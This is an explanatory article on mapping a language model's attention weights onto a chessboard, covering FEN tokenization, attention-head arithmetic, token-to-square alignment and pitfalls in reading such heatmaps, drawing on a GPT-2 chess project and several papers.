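# Mapping a language model's attention onto a chessboard

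## Attention, tokens and written chess positions

Language models are neural networks that continue a text, and almost all of them use a design called the transformer. As a transformer processes a text, it computes attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much each fragment of the text contributes to the processing of another. When the text describes a chess position, a researcher can shade the 64 squares of a board according to those weights to make a board heatmap. The model receives the position only as a line of text, but people tend to read the heatmap as a record of where the model "looked" on the board before it moved.

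The blog post *Training GPT-2 on Stockfish Games* (2024) describes a hobby project in which Poupart took GPT-2, a small language model that OpenAI released in 2019, and trained it further on games that the chess engine Stockfish had played against itself. Each prompt consists of the label "FEN:", a one-line description of a position, and the label "MOVE:" on the next line, after which the model writes a move. The model runs no search and receives no list of legal moves. Playing White against the model, Poupart moved the king's pawn to e3 and, after Black moved a pawn to e5, moved the queen to f3. The model replied by moving its pawn from c7 to c5, which Poupart counts as a blunder. In the last layer, most of the model's attention heads gave strong weight to the pawn on e5, although the model moved the pawn on c7.

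### From text to tokens

GPT-2 processes text as tokens rather than as individual letters or chess pieces. A separate program, the tokenizer, cuts the text into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary, and passes the number of each entry to the model. For each entry number, the model looks up a vector of several hundred learned values. All later computation works on these vectors.

Many tokenizers get their vocabulary from byte-pair encoding. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Neural Machine Translation of Rare Words with Subword Units*, brought the method into translation systems so that a model with a fixed vocabulary could still handle words that were rare or absent in its training data. The procedure starts from single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols in a large sample of text, and merges that pair into a new symbol. It then repeats the search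 and merge as many times as the designer chooses. In English, "t" and "h" merge early, and then "th" and "e". Frequent words end up whole and rare ones in several pieces, as *How Effective is Byte Pair Encoding for Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2022) summarises.

Chess notation is rare text, so the tokenizer splits it into character sequences that are common in ordinary writing. Poupart kept GPT-2's tokenizer unchanged, so "nb", a knight next to a bishop, is a single token, and an "r" that follows a space is a different token from an "r" that doesn't.

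### One attention head, step by step

Vectors at different positions in the text influence each other through attention heads. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the standard form of the attention head.

The last token of Poupart's prompt is the colon after "MOVE", where the model has to produce the first token of its move. The head multiplies the vector at the colon by a learned matrix to get a query. It also multiplies each position's vector by a second learned matrix to get a key, and by a third to get a value. The colon is the query token, and the tokens it can draw information from are the key tokens.

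Next the head compares the query with each key by taking their dot product: it multiplies the matching entries and adds up the results. The outcome is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. The head divides each dot product by √d, where d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into weights. Softmax raises the number e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so every weight is positive and the weights of one query sum to 1. Finally the head multiplies each value by its weight and adds them all up. Written for all query tokens at once, with the queries, keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, this is

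Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

Each row of the softmax matrix holds the weights of one query token. A board heatmap usually shows a single row.

Some invented numbers make the arithmetic concrete. Suppose d is 64 and the colon can draw on only three tokens, with dot products of 16, 8 and 0. Division by √64 = 8 gives scores of 2, 1 and 0. Raising e to these powers gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing by their sum gives weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Without the division by 8, the first token would take 99.97% of the weight. Vaswani and colleagues put the divisor in for this reason: dot products tend to grow with d, and a softmax that has nearly all its weight in one place gives training very little to adjust. (Poupart's post prints the formula without the divisor, presumably as shorthand.)

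Each query's weights must sum to 1, so a heatmap shows weight somewhere even when no token holds anything useful to that query. The weights also describe only part of what a head does. Queries and keys determine which tokens a head takes information from, while values determine what information it takes. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) points out that these two choices are separable. A heatmap of the weights leaves out the values, so a brightly shaded square may have contributed very little.

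### The causal mask

GPT-2 produces text from left to right, and during training it must not use the tokens it is supposed to predict. The causal mask prevents this by setting the score of every later token to minus infinity before the softmax. Since e to that power is 0, later tokens get no weight.

Attending only to earlier tokens is natural for prose, but for a chess position it introduces an asymmetry that the game does not have, because the one-line description lists the board from Black's back rank down to White's. At the token for a black pawn on e5, the model can draw on the ranks above but not on those below, where most of White's pieces usually stand. Only tokens that come after the whole board can draw on all of it.

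Causal masking does not seem to ruin a model's play. In *Causal Masking on Spatial Data*, Junkin and Nathanson (2025) trained a Llama model, a Meta language model, on written positions with the mask in place. It chose the engine's preferred move 58% of the time, compared with just over 60% for a model that read positions without a mask and 40% for a masked model that read lists of moves. These figures do not isolate the mask's effect, because the Llama model was larger than the move-list model, had already been trained on general text, and was given the legal moves in its prompt. Each result also comes from a single training run.

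### Heads, layers and the residual stream

A transformer has many attention heads, each with its own matrices. The smallest GPT-2 has twelve layers of twelve heads, so one query token has 144 sets of attention weights. Describing the model's attention to a square with one number therefore requires choosing a head or a way to combine the heads.

The heads of a layer work in parallel. Each multiplies its weighted sum by another learned matrix and adds the result to the vector at the query token's position. A feed-forward network then processes each position separately and adds its result too, so information moves between positions only through attention. Elhage and colleagues call the running total at each position the residual stream. It consists of the token's original vector plus everything the layers have added so far, and each layer takes its input from it. After the last layer, the model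 converts the total at the final position into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and one of these tokens becomes the start of the move.

Attention heatmaps are harder to interpret in later layers. In the first layer, the vector at the token "p" describes little more than a "p" at a certain place in the text. By the twelfth, eleven layers have added to it, and some of what they added may come from squares listed earlier in the string or from the label at the start of the prompt. A large weight in a late layer still points to that position in the text, but the information drawn from it may not be about the pawn.

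### A position in FEN

The one-line description in Poupart's prompt follows Forsyth-Edwards Notation, or FEN. After White's queen has gone to f3, it reads:

`rnbqkbnr/pppp1ppp/8/4p3/8/4PQ2/PPPP1PPP/RNB1KBNR b KQkq - 1 2`

Spaces separate six fields.

| Field | In this position | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Piece placement | `rnbqkbnr/…/RNB1KBNR` | What stands on each square |
| Side to move | `b` | Black |
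| Castling rights | `KQkq` | Both sides may still castle on either wing |
| En passant target | `-` | No such square |
| Halfmove clock | `1` | Single moves since the last capture or pawn move, for the fifty-move rule |
| Fullmove number | `2` | The game is in its second move |

The first field lists the ranks from 8 to 1, separated by slashes, and the squares within each rank from the a-file to the h-file. Capital letters stand for White's pieces and lowercase letters for Black's: K for king, Q for queen, R for rook, B for bishop, N for knight, P for pawn. A digit counts consecutive empty squares. If rank 5 is written `4p3`, the 4 covers a5 to d5, the black pawn stands on e5, and the 3 covers f5 to h5. An empty rank is written `8`.

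No character in the string names the square e5, so a reader has to locate that pawn by counting three slashes from the start, which gives rank 5, and then skipping four files. The number of squares each character represents also varies. The board field has 48 characters: 32 letters for the 32 pieces, nine digits that together represent the 32 empty squares, and seven slashes that represent no squares. Letters also change meaning between fields. The `b` after the board field is the side to move, not a bishop, and the `K` in `KQkq` is a castling right, not a king.

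One move can change the text in several places. When Black's pawn goes from c7 to c5, `pppp1ppp` becomes `pp1p1ppp` and `4p3` becomes `2p1p3`, so the pawn on e5 now follows a 1 instead of a 4, even though it hasn't moved. The side to move, the clock and the move number change too, and the en passant field may now contain c6, the square the pawn jumped over.

### The same position as a list of moves

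FEN describes a position but not the moves that led to it, while a record of the moves lists them and leaves the reader to work out the position. In UCI notation, named after the Universal Chess Interface that programs use to communicate with engines, a move is its start square followed by its end square. The game so far is `e2e3 e7e5 d1f3`, and the model's reply is `c7c5`.

Portable Game Notation, or PGN, is the usual format for storing whole games. It can have a header with the event and the players, followed by numbered moves in the shorthand chess players use, such as `1. e3 e5 2. Qf3`. The shorthand gives the piece and the square it lands on, and normally omits the square it came from. UCI gives both squares and omits the piece. White's kingside castling is `e1g1` in UCI and `O-O` in PGN, which doesn't include any squares.

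Replaying a game's moves leads to exactly one position, but different games can lead to the same one. If White brings out both knights in the first two moves and Black replies to the first with a knight to f6, the FEN does not show which knight White moved first. This loss seldom matters for choosing a move. The main exception is the rule that allows a draw when the same position occurs three times, because a single FEN does not record earlier positions.

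### Three forms of input

A chess network's input can be a text description of the board, a separate token for each square, or only the moves. This format determines what an attention weight refers to.

With FEN text, an attention weight points to a fragment of a string, which may stand for one piece, several pieces, a run of empty squares or no square at all. Shading a board requires an alignment, a rule that matches each token to the square or squares it stands for, if any. Positions can also be written in other formats. In *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, Dionisopoulos, Majamaki and Ammanabrolu (2026) compared plain FEN, FEN with added spaces, and a board drawn as eight lines of letters and dots. A baseline model scored about equally well on all three, and they chose the drawn board after looking at the outputs.

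The way a position is written can still matter when average scores are equal. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2025) asked six commercial language models, including GPT-5.1, to evaluate 500 positions without pawns, and then the same positions with the board rotated 180 degrees. The rotation changes the string but leaves the value of the position the same, or nearly the same where castling rights are lost. Even the most consistent model gave evaluations within three pawns of each other for only 10.6% of the pairs. Such positions rarely occur in real games, but the result is a reason not to assume that a model given a FEN works with the board a human would set up from it.

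A square-token model receives the squares of the board as input instead of text. In *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (2024), the input is 64 vectors, one for each square, and each vector records what stands on the square now and what stood there in the past seven positions. The networks of Leela Chess Zero, a strong open-source engine, include models of this type, and Jenner, Kapur and colleagues studied one of them in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Each attention weight in these models runs from one square to another, whether or not either is occupied. A head's weights form a 64 by 64 grid, and each row has one weight per square, so it can be drawn directly on the board as a heatmap.

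Some models fall between these two forms. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) started from FEN but wrote a full stop for every empty square. Every position then takes exactly 77 tokens, with one for each of the 64 squares and 13 for the remaining fields. They also removed the causal mask, so each square's token can attend to the entire board.

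A move-sequence model receives only the moves. Toshniwal and colleagues, in *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* (2021), split UCI moves into squares, so the example game becomes the six tokens e2, e3, e7, e5, d1 and f3. Their vocabulary has 77 entries, which is unrelated to the length of Ruoss and colleagues' input. Karvonen's Chess-GPT, the subject of *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, processes PGN one character at a time. Other designs break up each move further. *CHSM8* (2026), for example, has separate fields for the start square, end square and piece type, because a model that treats `Nf3` and `Nd2` as unrelated strings has to learn from scratch that both are knight moves.

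In a move-sequence model, an attention weight points to a past move or to part of one. A large weight on the token f3 points to the arrival of a piece there on a particular turn, and that piece may have left long ago. A rook that has stayed on a8 since the start of the game has no token, so it can't receive any weight.

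## Deciding which squares a token stands for

An alignment maps each token in a FEN prompt to one square, several squares or none. A program can build it by finding the squares that each character of the FEN stands for, then combining the squares for the characters in each token.

### From characters to squares, and from squares to tokens

The first half of the procedure needs only the FEN. A program starts at a8 and reads the board field from left to right:

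- A letter stands for the current square, and the program then moves one file to the right.
- A digit n stands for the current square and the n − 1 squares after it, and the program moves n files to the right.
- A slash stands for no square. The program drops one rank and returns to the a-file.
- A space ends the board field, and nothing after it stands for a square.

If the seventh rank reads `npp3p1`, there is a knight on a7 and pawns on b7, c7 and g7. The `3` covers d7, e7 and f7, and the `1` covers h7. Every rank has to add up to eight files, so the program can easily catch mistakes. A cruder program that searched the whole prompt for piece letters would also match letters in the side-to-move and castling fields.

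The second half depends on the tokenizer. Most tokenizer software can report offsets, the positions in the text where each token begins and ends. For each token, the program collects the squares it found in the first half for all the characters between those positions.

In Poupart's prompt, the board field comes after the label "FEN:" and a space, so it starts at the prompt's sixth character, and the program has to shift its count to match. GPT-2's tokenizer also attaches a space to the letters that follow it, so the token that holds a piece on a8 begins one character before the board field. A program that accepted only tokens entirely inside the field would lose that piece, so it is safer to accept any token that overlaps the field.

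An alignment between tokens and squares holds for only one position, because moving a single pawn may change how the tokenizer groups the other pawns on its rank.

### The alignment as a matrix

It helps to write the alignment as a matrix M with one row per token and 64 columns, one per square. The entry in row i and column j is the fraction of token i's weight that goes to square j. If a is the row of attention weights for one query token in one head, the shades of the 64 squares are

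b = aM

This notation describes what people do when they draw these heatmaps and is not a formula from the literature. The row for a token that holds a single pawn on g7 has a 1 in the g7 column and zeros elsewhere. The row for a slash on its own or a castling right is all zeros.

The useful quantity is the sum of each row. If rᵢ is the sum of row i, the shades on the whole board add up to

Σⱼ bⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢrᵢ

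A query's attention weights, a, sum to 1. As long as no row of the alignment sums to more than 1, the total attention on the board can't exceed 1, and any shortfall is attention to tokens that the alignment doesn't assign to any square. A row that sums to more than 1 counts some attention twice.

### Tokens that cover several squares

A token has one attention weight per query and head, however many squares it covers. If it covers k squares, there are three obvious ways to map that weight onto the board, each giving the token a different row in the token-to-square matrix. Copying the weight to each square puts a 1 in each of the k columns, so the row sums to k. Splitting it evenly puts 1/k in each of those columns, so the row sums to 1. Leaving the token off the board makes the row all zeros.

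A real tokenization shows how much the choice matters. Dionisopoulos and colleagues list the tokens that Qwen2.5, a family of open language models from Alibaba, produces from a middlegame position. The tokenizer splits the seventh rank, `npp3p1`, into `/n`, `pp`, `3`, `p` and `1`, where the slash separates it from the previous rank, and the second rank, `PPP3PP`, into `PPP`, `3` and `PP`. The weights in the table are invented and add up to 0.63. The other 0.37 of the query's attention is elsewhere in the prompt.

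| Token | Squares | Weight of the token | Each square if copied | Each square if split | Each square if shared tokens stay off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| `/n` | a7 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| `pp` | b7, c7 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0 |
| `3` | d7, e7, f7 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |
| `p` | g7 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| `1` | h7 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| `PPP` | a2, b2, c2 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 0 |
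| `3` | d2, e2, f2 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0 |
| `PP` | g2, h2 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0 |
| Total over both ranks | | 0.63 | 1.35 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

Only splitting preserves the total. Copying puts 1.35 on two ranks, although the query's attention over the entire prompt sums to only 1. Leaving shared tokens off the board keeps 0.18 and shows White's second rank as blank, although that rank received almost a third of the query's attention. The darkest squares are White's pawns on a2, b2 and c2 with copying, but Black's knight on a7 is darkest with splitting.

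Rescaling the copied version to sum to 1 doesn't correct the overcounting. The `PPP` token received 29% of the attention on these two ranks, but it would still take up 40% of the shading because the copying counted it three times. Copied shades can still be read individually, as long as they aren't added together. Each one shows the weight of the token that contains the square, which is an upper limit on the square's own share.

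Splitting has a different fault. Whoever draws the heatmap has to assume the even division, since the attention weights contain no information about the inside of a token. Splitting also makes a piece look paler when it shares a token with its neighbours. A pawn on a2 with its own token and a weight of 0.18 would be three times as dark as the same pawn inside a `PPP` token of the same weight. Splitting works well for measuring attention to a group, such as White's pawns, provided that no token mixes members of the group with other pieces. Leaving the token undivided is better for statements about a single square. The heatmap can then outline the squares that share the token and print its weight once.

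Digits raise the further question of whether empty squares belong on the heatmap at all. Poupart's tool keeps only the attention on pieces and adds the digits to a catch-all category outside the board. In the example, that would take another 0.11 off the two ranks. The cost is that most chess moves end on an empty square, so a heatmap of pieces alone cannot show attention to the places where a piece might go. Putting the digits on the board recovers little of this, because a `3` cannot show which of its three squares mattered. (Poupart's post leaves it open whether the tool copies or splits the weight of a token with two pieces.)

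The `/n` token covers only one square, but half of its characters are a slash, which marks the start of a new rank. A model may well attend to slashes to work out where the pieces stand. A program could give a7 the full 0.12, or divide by characters and give it 0.06. In the second case, the knight is no darker than the pawns on a2, b2 and c2 under even splitting. In this position, the tokenizer merges three slashes with the piece that follows and leaves four on their own, so attention to the ends of ranks shows up in only some places on the board.

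GPT-2 has two tokens for "r", one with a space before it and one without. Both mean a black rook, and the alignment sends both to the right square, which hides the difference between them. Within the board field, only the character for a8 can follow a space, so at the start of a game Black's two rooks reach the model as parts of different tokens, with different learned vectors. If a head attends to one corner and not the other, the cause may be the space rather than the rooks.

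### Patterns that come from the tokenizer

Three neighbouring squares may have exactly the same shade because a single token's weight is drawn on all three, but a chess player will see a chess reason for the pattern. For example, three equally dark pawns in front of a castled king look like attention to the king's shelter. Poupart calls such patterns illusory and advises readers to check each token's raw weight before trusting shading from a token that covers more than one square.

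A horizontal strip of equal shades is more suspect than a diagonal one, because FEN lists squares rank by rank, so squares that share a token are nearly always neighbours on one rank. Merging does not group squares along a file or a diagonal, although rooks, bishops and queens attack along those lines as well.

Merging can also decide which pieces a head seems to attend to. Head 7 in the first layer of Poupart's GPT-2 model focuses on knights, but only on those that share a token with another piece. Poupart illustrates this with a position from the fifth move:

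`r1b1k1nr/pppp1ppp/2n1pq2/8/1b1PP3/2NQ4/PPP2PPP/R1B1KBNR`

In this position, 78% of the query's attention falls on tokens for pieces. The board has four knights. In the string, the knight on g8 is next to a rook (`nr`), the one on c3 is next to a queen (`NQ`), and the one on g1 is between a bishop and a rook (`BNR`). The knight on c6 is between two digits (`2n1`), which represent empty squares, so it doesn't share a token with another piece. Which of the other three knights share a token with a neighboring piece depends on GPT-2's vocabulary.

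If a head ignores the knight on c6, the way the text is split into tokens offers a simpler explanation than chess does. A first-layer head works on vectors that come almost straight from the vocabulary, where "n" and "nr" are separate entries and nothing in their vectors marks in advance that both include a knight. GPT-2 had also learned its vectors from ordinary text before Poupart trained it on chess. The head may respond to a handful of letter pairs rather than to knights as such. If the rook left h8, the knight on g8 would no longer be written as part of "nr" and might drop out of the heatmap without having moved.

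Poupart writes that it is hard to tell what the model learned from paired tokens. The post presents the finding as rough and preliminary and illustrates it with one position. The finding is still a useful warning about labels such as "knight head", because even a head in the first layer, where interpretation should be easiest, may follow the tokenizer's groupings instead of the pieces.

The size of the groups may also change with the type of position. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus, 500 common opening positions, 500 positions reached by random moves, and 500 positions with randomly placed pieces. All the models suggested illegal moves more often as the positions became less familiar. One explanation Pleiss and colleagues consider is that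 the tokenizer compresses common FEN strings into large tokens and breaks unusual ones into single characters.

They did not test this, and their data contain a strong competing explanation. The side to move was in check in 54% of the randomly arranged positions, against 0.4% of the openings, and the positions in check produced more than half of each model's illegal moves on the random boards. Token size still seems likely to differ, because the random positions had at most 11 pieces a side, and fewer pieces usually means fewer adjacent letters for a tokenizer to merge. A heatmap of an opening would then be coarser than a heatmap of a sparse endgame, regardless of how the model processes either position.

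### Changing the text so that squares keep their own tokens

Anyone who trains a model can avoid most of these problems by changing how the prompt represents the board, but the change has to come before training. Poupart's model, for example, learned from plain FEN, so switching formats when drawing the heatmap would give it input unlike anything in its chess training.

A digit can stand for several squares, and neighbouring characters can merge into one token. These are separate faults, and the formats below differ in which they remove. The example rank is again `npp3p1`.

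| Format | The rank as text | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Plain FEN | `npp3p1` | Digits cover several squares, and characters merge |
| FEN with spaces | `n p p 3 p 1` | Digits still cover several squares |
| Drawn board | `n p p . . . p .` | The last square can merge with the line break |
| Expanded FEN, one token per character | `npp...p.` | Slashes remain as separate tokens |
| Fixed-length format | `npp...p.` | No slashes, and every square has a fixed place |

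Putting spaces between the characters stops them from merging, but Dionisopoulos and colleagues found that Qwen2.5's tokenizer then treats letters and digits inconsistently. It encodes a space followed by "p" as one token, but a space followed by "2" as two tokens. Attention can therefore fall on the space before a digit, and the alignment has to place that space token somewhere on the board or drop it.

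The drawn board avoids this and gives each empty square its own symbol. Late in training, however, Dionisopoulos and colleagues noticed that the tokenizers of recent Qwen and Llama models merge a full stop, which marks an empty square, with the line break after it, but keep a pawn and its line break separate. An empty square on the h-file is therefore a different token from an empty square anywhere else. The alignment is unaffected, since the token still covers one square, but the h-file may look different for reasons unrelated to chess. Adding a space before each line break fixes the problem, and their released code includes a corrected format.

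The three formats scored similarly in their preliminary tests, but this is weak evidence that the format makes no difference. The 7-billion-parameter model they started from gave a legal move in only 8% of 400 test positions, so there may have been little skill for a better format to improve. They were also concerned that plain FEN's merged characters may limit generalisation and that its uneven ranks may hinder spatial understanding. Both concerns are plausible, but neither effect was measured.

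Poupart proposed expanding the digits instead. The model's download page, *Model Card for gpt2-stockfish-debug* by yp-edu, suggests rewriting `r2qk3` as `r11qk111`, so that every square has a character. This might not be enough if the tokenizer is unchanged. Strings like "11" and "..." are common in ordinary text, so a byte-pair vocabulary probably contains them as single entries, and the empty squares would merge again.

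Junkin and Nathanson wrote a full stop for each empty square, so that `r1bqk2r` became `r.bqk..r`, and forced the tokenizer to treat every character separately. Llama's tokenizer would otherwise have merged "pk", a pawn next to a king, into one token. With the default tokenizers, neither their Llama model nor a smaller model, Pythia, converged, meaning that the training error did not settle at a low level. Both trained stably after the changes.

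This is the most direct evidence that merged tokens can harm the model itself as well as the heatmap. But Junkin and Nathanson changed the digits and the merges at the same time, so their result does not show which mattered, and they note that other strategies might also have worked. Poupart trained a GPT-2 model on raw FEN with its original tokenizer and reports that it plays decently, which is evidence against a general rule. It is more likely that merged tokens make the board harder to learn, to a degree that depends on the model and the training set-up.

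In their main experiment, which compared written boards with lists of moves, they also estimated playing strength on the Elo scale, where a higher number means a stronger player. Based on games against weakened versions of Stockfish, they rated the board model without a causal mask at 2680, the masked Llama model at 2630 and the move-list model at 2000. (Elsewhere in the paper, they give the gap between the last two as about 500 points.) They suggest, as an intuition rather than a proof, that a model given a list of moves must reconstruct the board before choosing a move, while a model given a FEN can skip the reconstruction.

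The gap is large, but the models differed in more than input format. The board models learned from positions labelled with the engine's best move. The move-list model learned to continue whole games in which Stockfish played White against engines of very different strengths, so its training text included many weak moves by Black. For the same reason, it played only White in the rating games. All the board models in the comparison had a separate token for every square, so the result favours a well-tokenized board over a list of moves but does not show how a board with merged tokens would have fared.

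Another option is to extend the model's vocabulary. *Training code for baseline*, a post on the forum of the competition platform AIcrowd, describes a chess model built on Qwen3 in which each square and each piece has its own unambiguous token. Its developer, assessing their own system, reports faster training, far fewer illegal moves, and an encoding much more compact than a drawn board. Such tokens would remove the ambiguity in a heatmap, but the alignment would have to add the weight on a square's token to the weight on the token for the piece there.

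Ruoss and colleagues went furthest in making the text regular. Besides writing out the empty squares, they dropped the slashes and padded the other fields with full stops, so every square has a fixed place in the input. Counting the board tokens from 0 at a8, token k stands for the square on file k mod 8, with the a-file as 0, and rank 8 − ⌊k/8⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down. Token 28 is therefore on file 4 and rank 5, which is e5, whatever stands there. The part of M that covers the board becomes the identity matrix. Copying, splitting and leaving off shared tokens all give the same heatmap, because no token covers more than one square.

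Some symbols still have more than one meaning. A full stop can be an empty square or padding in the castling field, and only its place in the input tells them apart. The fixed length makes this manageable because the model can learn a separate vector for each place. The largest model that Ruoss and colleagues trained reached an Elo of 2895 in fast games against people on the website Lichess, so the format is compatible with strong play. Their reported comparisons don't test the format itself, since they vary things like the amount of data, the size of the model and the training target.

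Their description also contains a small discrepancy. They list 64 characters for the board, one for the side to move, four for castling, two for en passant, two for the halfmove clock and three for the move number, which makes 76, but they give the length as 77. The input sizes of their models, 78 and 79, fit a position of 77 tokens with one or two more added. A third character for the halfmove clock would account for the difference, since the clock can reach 100 before the game ends in a draw, as Chess.com explains in *Forsyth-Edwards Notation (FEN)*. This is only a guess. The exact layout matters for a heatmap because if the program starts reading the board one token too early or too late, every shade moves over by one square, and shades at the edge of the board wrap around to the neighbouring rank. The picture would still look normal, so it is worth checking a few tokens against a known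 position first.

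## Handling tokens that are not pieces or squares

Part of a query's attention usually falls on text that doesn't represent a square, such as the castling rights or the word "MOVE". A board heatmap doesn't show that attention, so a reader can't tell from the heatmap alone how much is missing. *Training GPT-2 on Stockfish Games* deals with this by printing three totals next to each board.

### Config, Meta and Dump

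Poupart's tool sorts the tokens into three groups and adds up the query's attention weights in each:

- Config, the configuration share, is the attention on tokens for pieces. The tool draws only this part on the board.
- Meta, the metadata share, is the attention on the last part of the FEN: side to move, castling rights, en passant target and the two counters.
- Dump, the remainder, is the attention on all other tokens.

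The post does not list the tokens in Dump, but based on the other two definitions, they almost certainly include the digits for empty squares, the slashes between ranks, and the labels "FEN:" and "MOVE:". If the query is a later token of the move, Dump also contains the part of the move that the model has already written. With a tokenizer like Qwen2.5's, which can put a slash and a knight in one token, the scheme would need another rule for mixed tokens.

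Poupart gives the totals for two heatmaps:

| Heatmap | Config | Meta | Dump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, head 7, in the position with four knights | 0.78 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| Layer 12, head 2, after White's queen has gone to f3 | 0.95 | 0.01 | 0.04 |

(The first row adds up to 1.01, presumably because of rounding.) As a rule of thumb, Poupart suggests leaving out any heatmap with less than 50% of the attention on pieces. Both of these are well above that threshold. Poupart calls the scheme a simple workaround for a tokenizer that doesn't suit chess, and advises readers to check the three totals every time.

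The totals describe only one head, so a low Meta share doesn't mean that the model ignored whose turn it was. In the second heatmap, the head gives 1% of its attention to all the later FEN fields together, including the `b` that marks it as Black's turn, yet the model still moved a black pawn. It may have got the side to move from another head or an earlier layer, or inferred it from the board, where White has made one more move than Black.

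### Empty squares matter too

The model's download page, by yp-edu, has three example prompts, and one of them carries the title "Checkmate Possible":

`4r1k1/1p1b1ppp/8/8/3P4/2P5/1q3PPP/6K1`

It is Black's turn, and Black can give mate by moving the rook from e8 to e1, but only because all seven squares from e7 down to e1 are empty. In the string, those squares belong to seven separate digits: a `1` in the seventh rank, both `8`s, and then the `4`, `5`, `3` and `6` in the ranks below. If a head collected information about the open file from those digits, nearly all its attention would be counted in Dump, along with any attention on the word "MOVE". Its heatmap would be almost blank, and the 50% rule would exclude it.

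The position after the queen's move to f3 has a similar problem. Black has no captures, so every legal move ends on an empty square. The model chose c7c5, and c5 is one of the four empty squares that the `4` in `4p3` represents. The whole remainder is 0.04, so if that digit has its own token, the head gave it at most 4% of its attention. The three totals don't give a more precise figure.

Attention on a digit may not be about empty squares, though. The `4` in `4p3` also puts the pawn on the e-file, so a head may use it to locate the pawn. Drawing the digit's weight on a5 to d5 would hide this possibility. Reporting a separate total for digits avoids guessing what the attention is for.

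The Meta group also combines different kinds of information. The en passant field can contain a square, such as `c6` after c7c5, and attention on it counts as Meta even though it refers to a place on the board. The castling right `K` depends on White's king being on e1 and its rook on h1. The counters rarely affect which move is best, while the side to move always matters. A Meta share of 0.10, as in the first heatmap, could come from any of these fields.

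### Rescaling hides a low share

Plotting programs often stretch the colour scale so that the highest value on the board gets the strongest colour. This makes faint heatmaps easier to see, but it removes the information in the configuration share. The weights below are invented:

| Piece | Head A | Head B | Either head after division by its maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pawn on e5 | 0.40 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
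| Queen on f3 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| Pawn on c7 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.25 |
| Four other pieces, each | 0.05 | 0.005 | 0.125 |
| Configuration share | 0.90 | 0.09 | |

The two boards look identical after rescaling, although head B has 91% of its attention elsewhere.

Rescaling can also make a head that puts almost no attention on the board appear to put a lot there. Suppose each of 32 pieces has a weight between 0.0010 and 0.0012, so the configuration share is below 4%. After division by the maximum, every piece has at least 83% of the full colour. If the scale also starts at the lowest weight instead of zero, a difference of 0.0002 covers the entire range from palest to darkest, so pieces with nearly equal weights look very different.

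In some cases it is better to divide each shade by the configuration share, so that the shades sum to 1 and show how the attention on pieces was divided among them. The share should then appear next to the picture. For comparing heads, the safest choice is one fixed scale for all the boards, even if most of them come out pale.

### What a 50% cut-off means

A 50% share of attention on board tokens is high or low only relative to the share they would get if the head spread its attention evenly. If m of the n tokens count as board tokens, that baseline is m/n. It depends on the tokenizer, the position and the wording of the prompt.

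The next table uses two inputs, Poupart's prompt format, split by an imaginary tokenizer into one token per character, and the fixed-length input of Ruoss and colleagues. The last column gives the weight an average board token needs, relative to an average other token, for the board to receive 50% of the total attention.

| Input | Board tokens | All tokens | Board's share if attention is even | Relative weight needed for 50% |
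|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting position, pieces only | 32 | 67 | 48% | 1.1 |
| yp-edu's checkmate position, pieces only | 14 | 59 | 24% | 3.2 |
| Fixed-length input, starting position, pieces only | 32 | 77 | 42% | 1.4 |
| Fixed-length input, all squares | 64 | 77 | 83% | 0.2 |

With the same prompt format, the rule is about three times as strict in the checkmate position as at the start of the game because there are fewer pieces. Someone who applied it throughout a game would discard more heatmaps towards the end, and could conclude that the model pays less attention to the board in endgames.

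With the fixed-length input, the rule hardly filters anything if all squares count. A head could give an average square only a fifth of the weight of an average other token and still pass. A head with no preference would give squares 83% of its weight, so even a share as high as 70% is below that baseline.

Merged tokens change the baseline again. The two ranks from the Qwen2.5 example, `/npp3p1` and `PPP3PP`, contain nine piece letters among 13 characters, or 69%. The tokenizer splits them into eight tokens, five of which (63%) include a piece. Counting `/n` as a slash instead of a piece would lower the share to 50%.

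The baseline for Poupart's two heatmaps depends on how GPT-2's tokenizer groups the characters. If every character had its own token, evenly spread attention would put 41% on the pieces in the first position and 44% in the second. The reported shares, 78% and 95%, are about twice that. This suggests that both heatmaps show heads that favour pieces, though the exact factor would change with the real token counts. The tokens are quick to count with the tokenizer, so there is little reason to report a configuration share without its baseline.

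In the same post, Poupart sketches an encoding that would remove most of the problem. It has 64 board tokens, one for each square, and adds the castling rights, en passant target and counters to the tokens' positional encodings, the vectors that mark where each token stands. Only a special token for pooling the whole input would lie outside the board. The board's share of attention would be close to 100% for nearly every head, so it would no longer be very informative about any of them. A large weight on e1 could also reflect the castling information added there rather than the king.

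The cut-off also doesn't measure how attention is distributed among the pieces. A head that puts 45% of its attention on the board, with 40 percentage points on a single bishop, fails the rule, while a head that spreads 95% evenly over 32 pieces passes, although its heatmap has no pattern to interpret. The rule is useful as a warning against reading faint maps, which is how Poupart uses it, but it is a poor filter for choosing which heads to study.

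### Attention sinks

A large remainder often comes from attention sinks, which are tokens that draw a lot of attention although their content matters little to the prediction. Many transformers have them, and the sink is usually the first token of the text.

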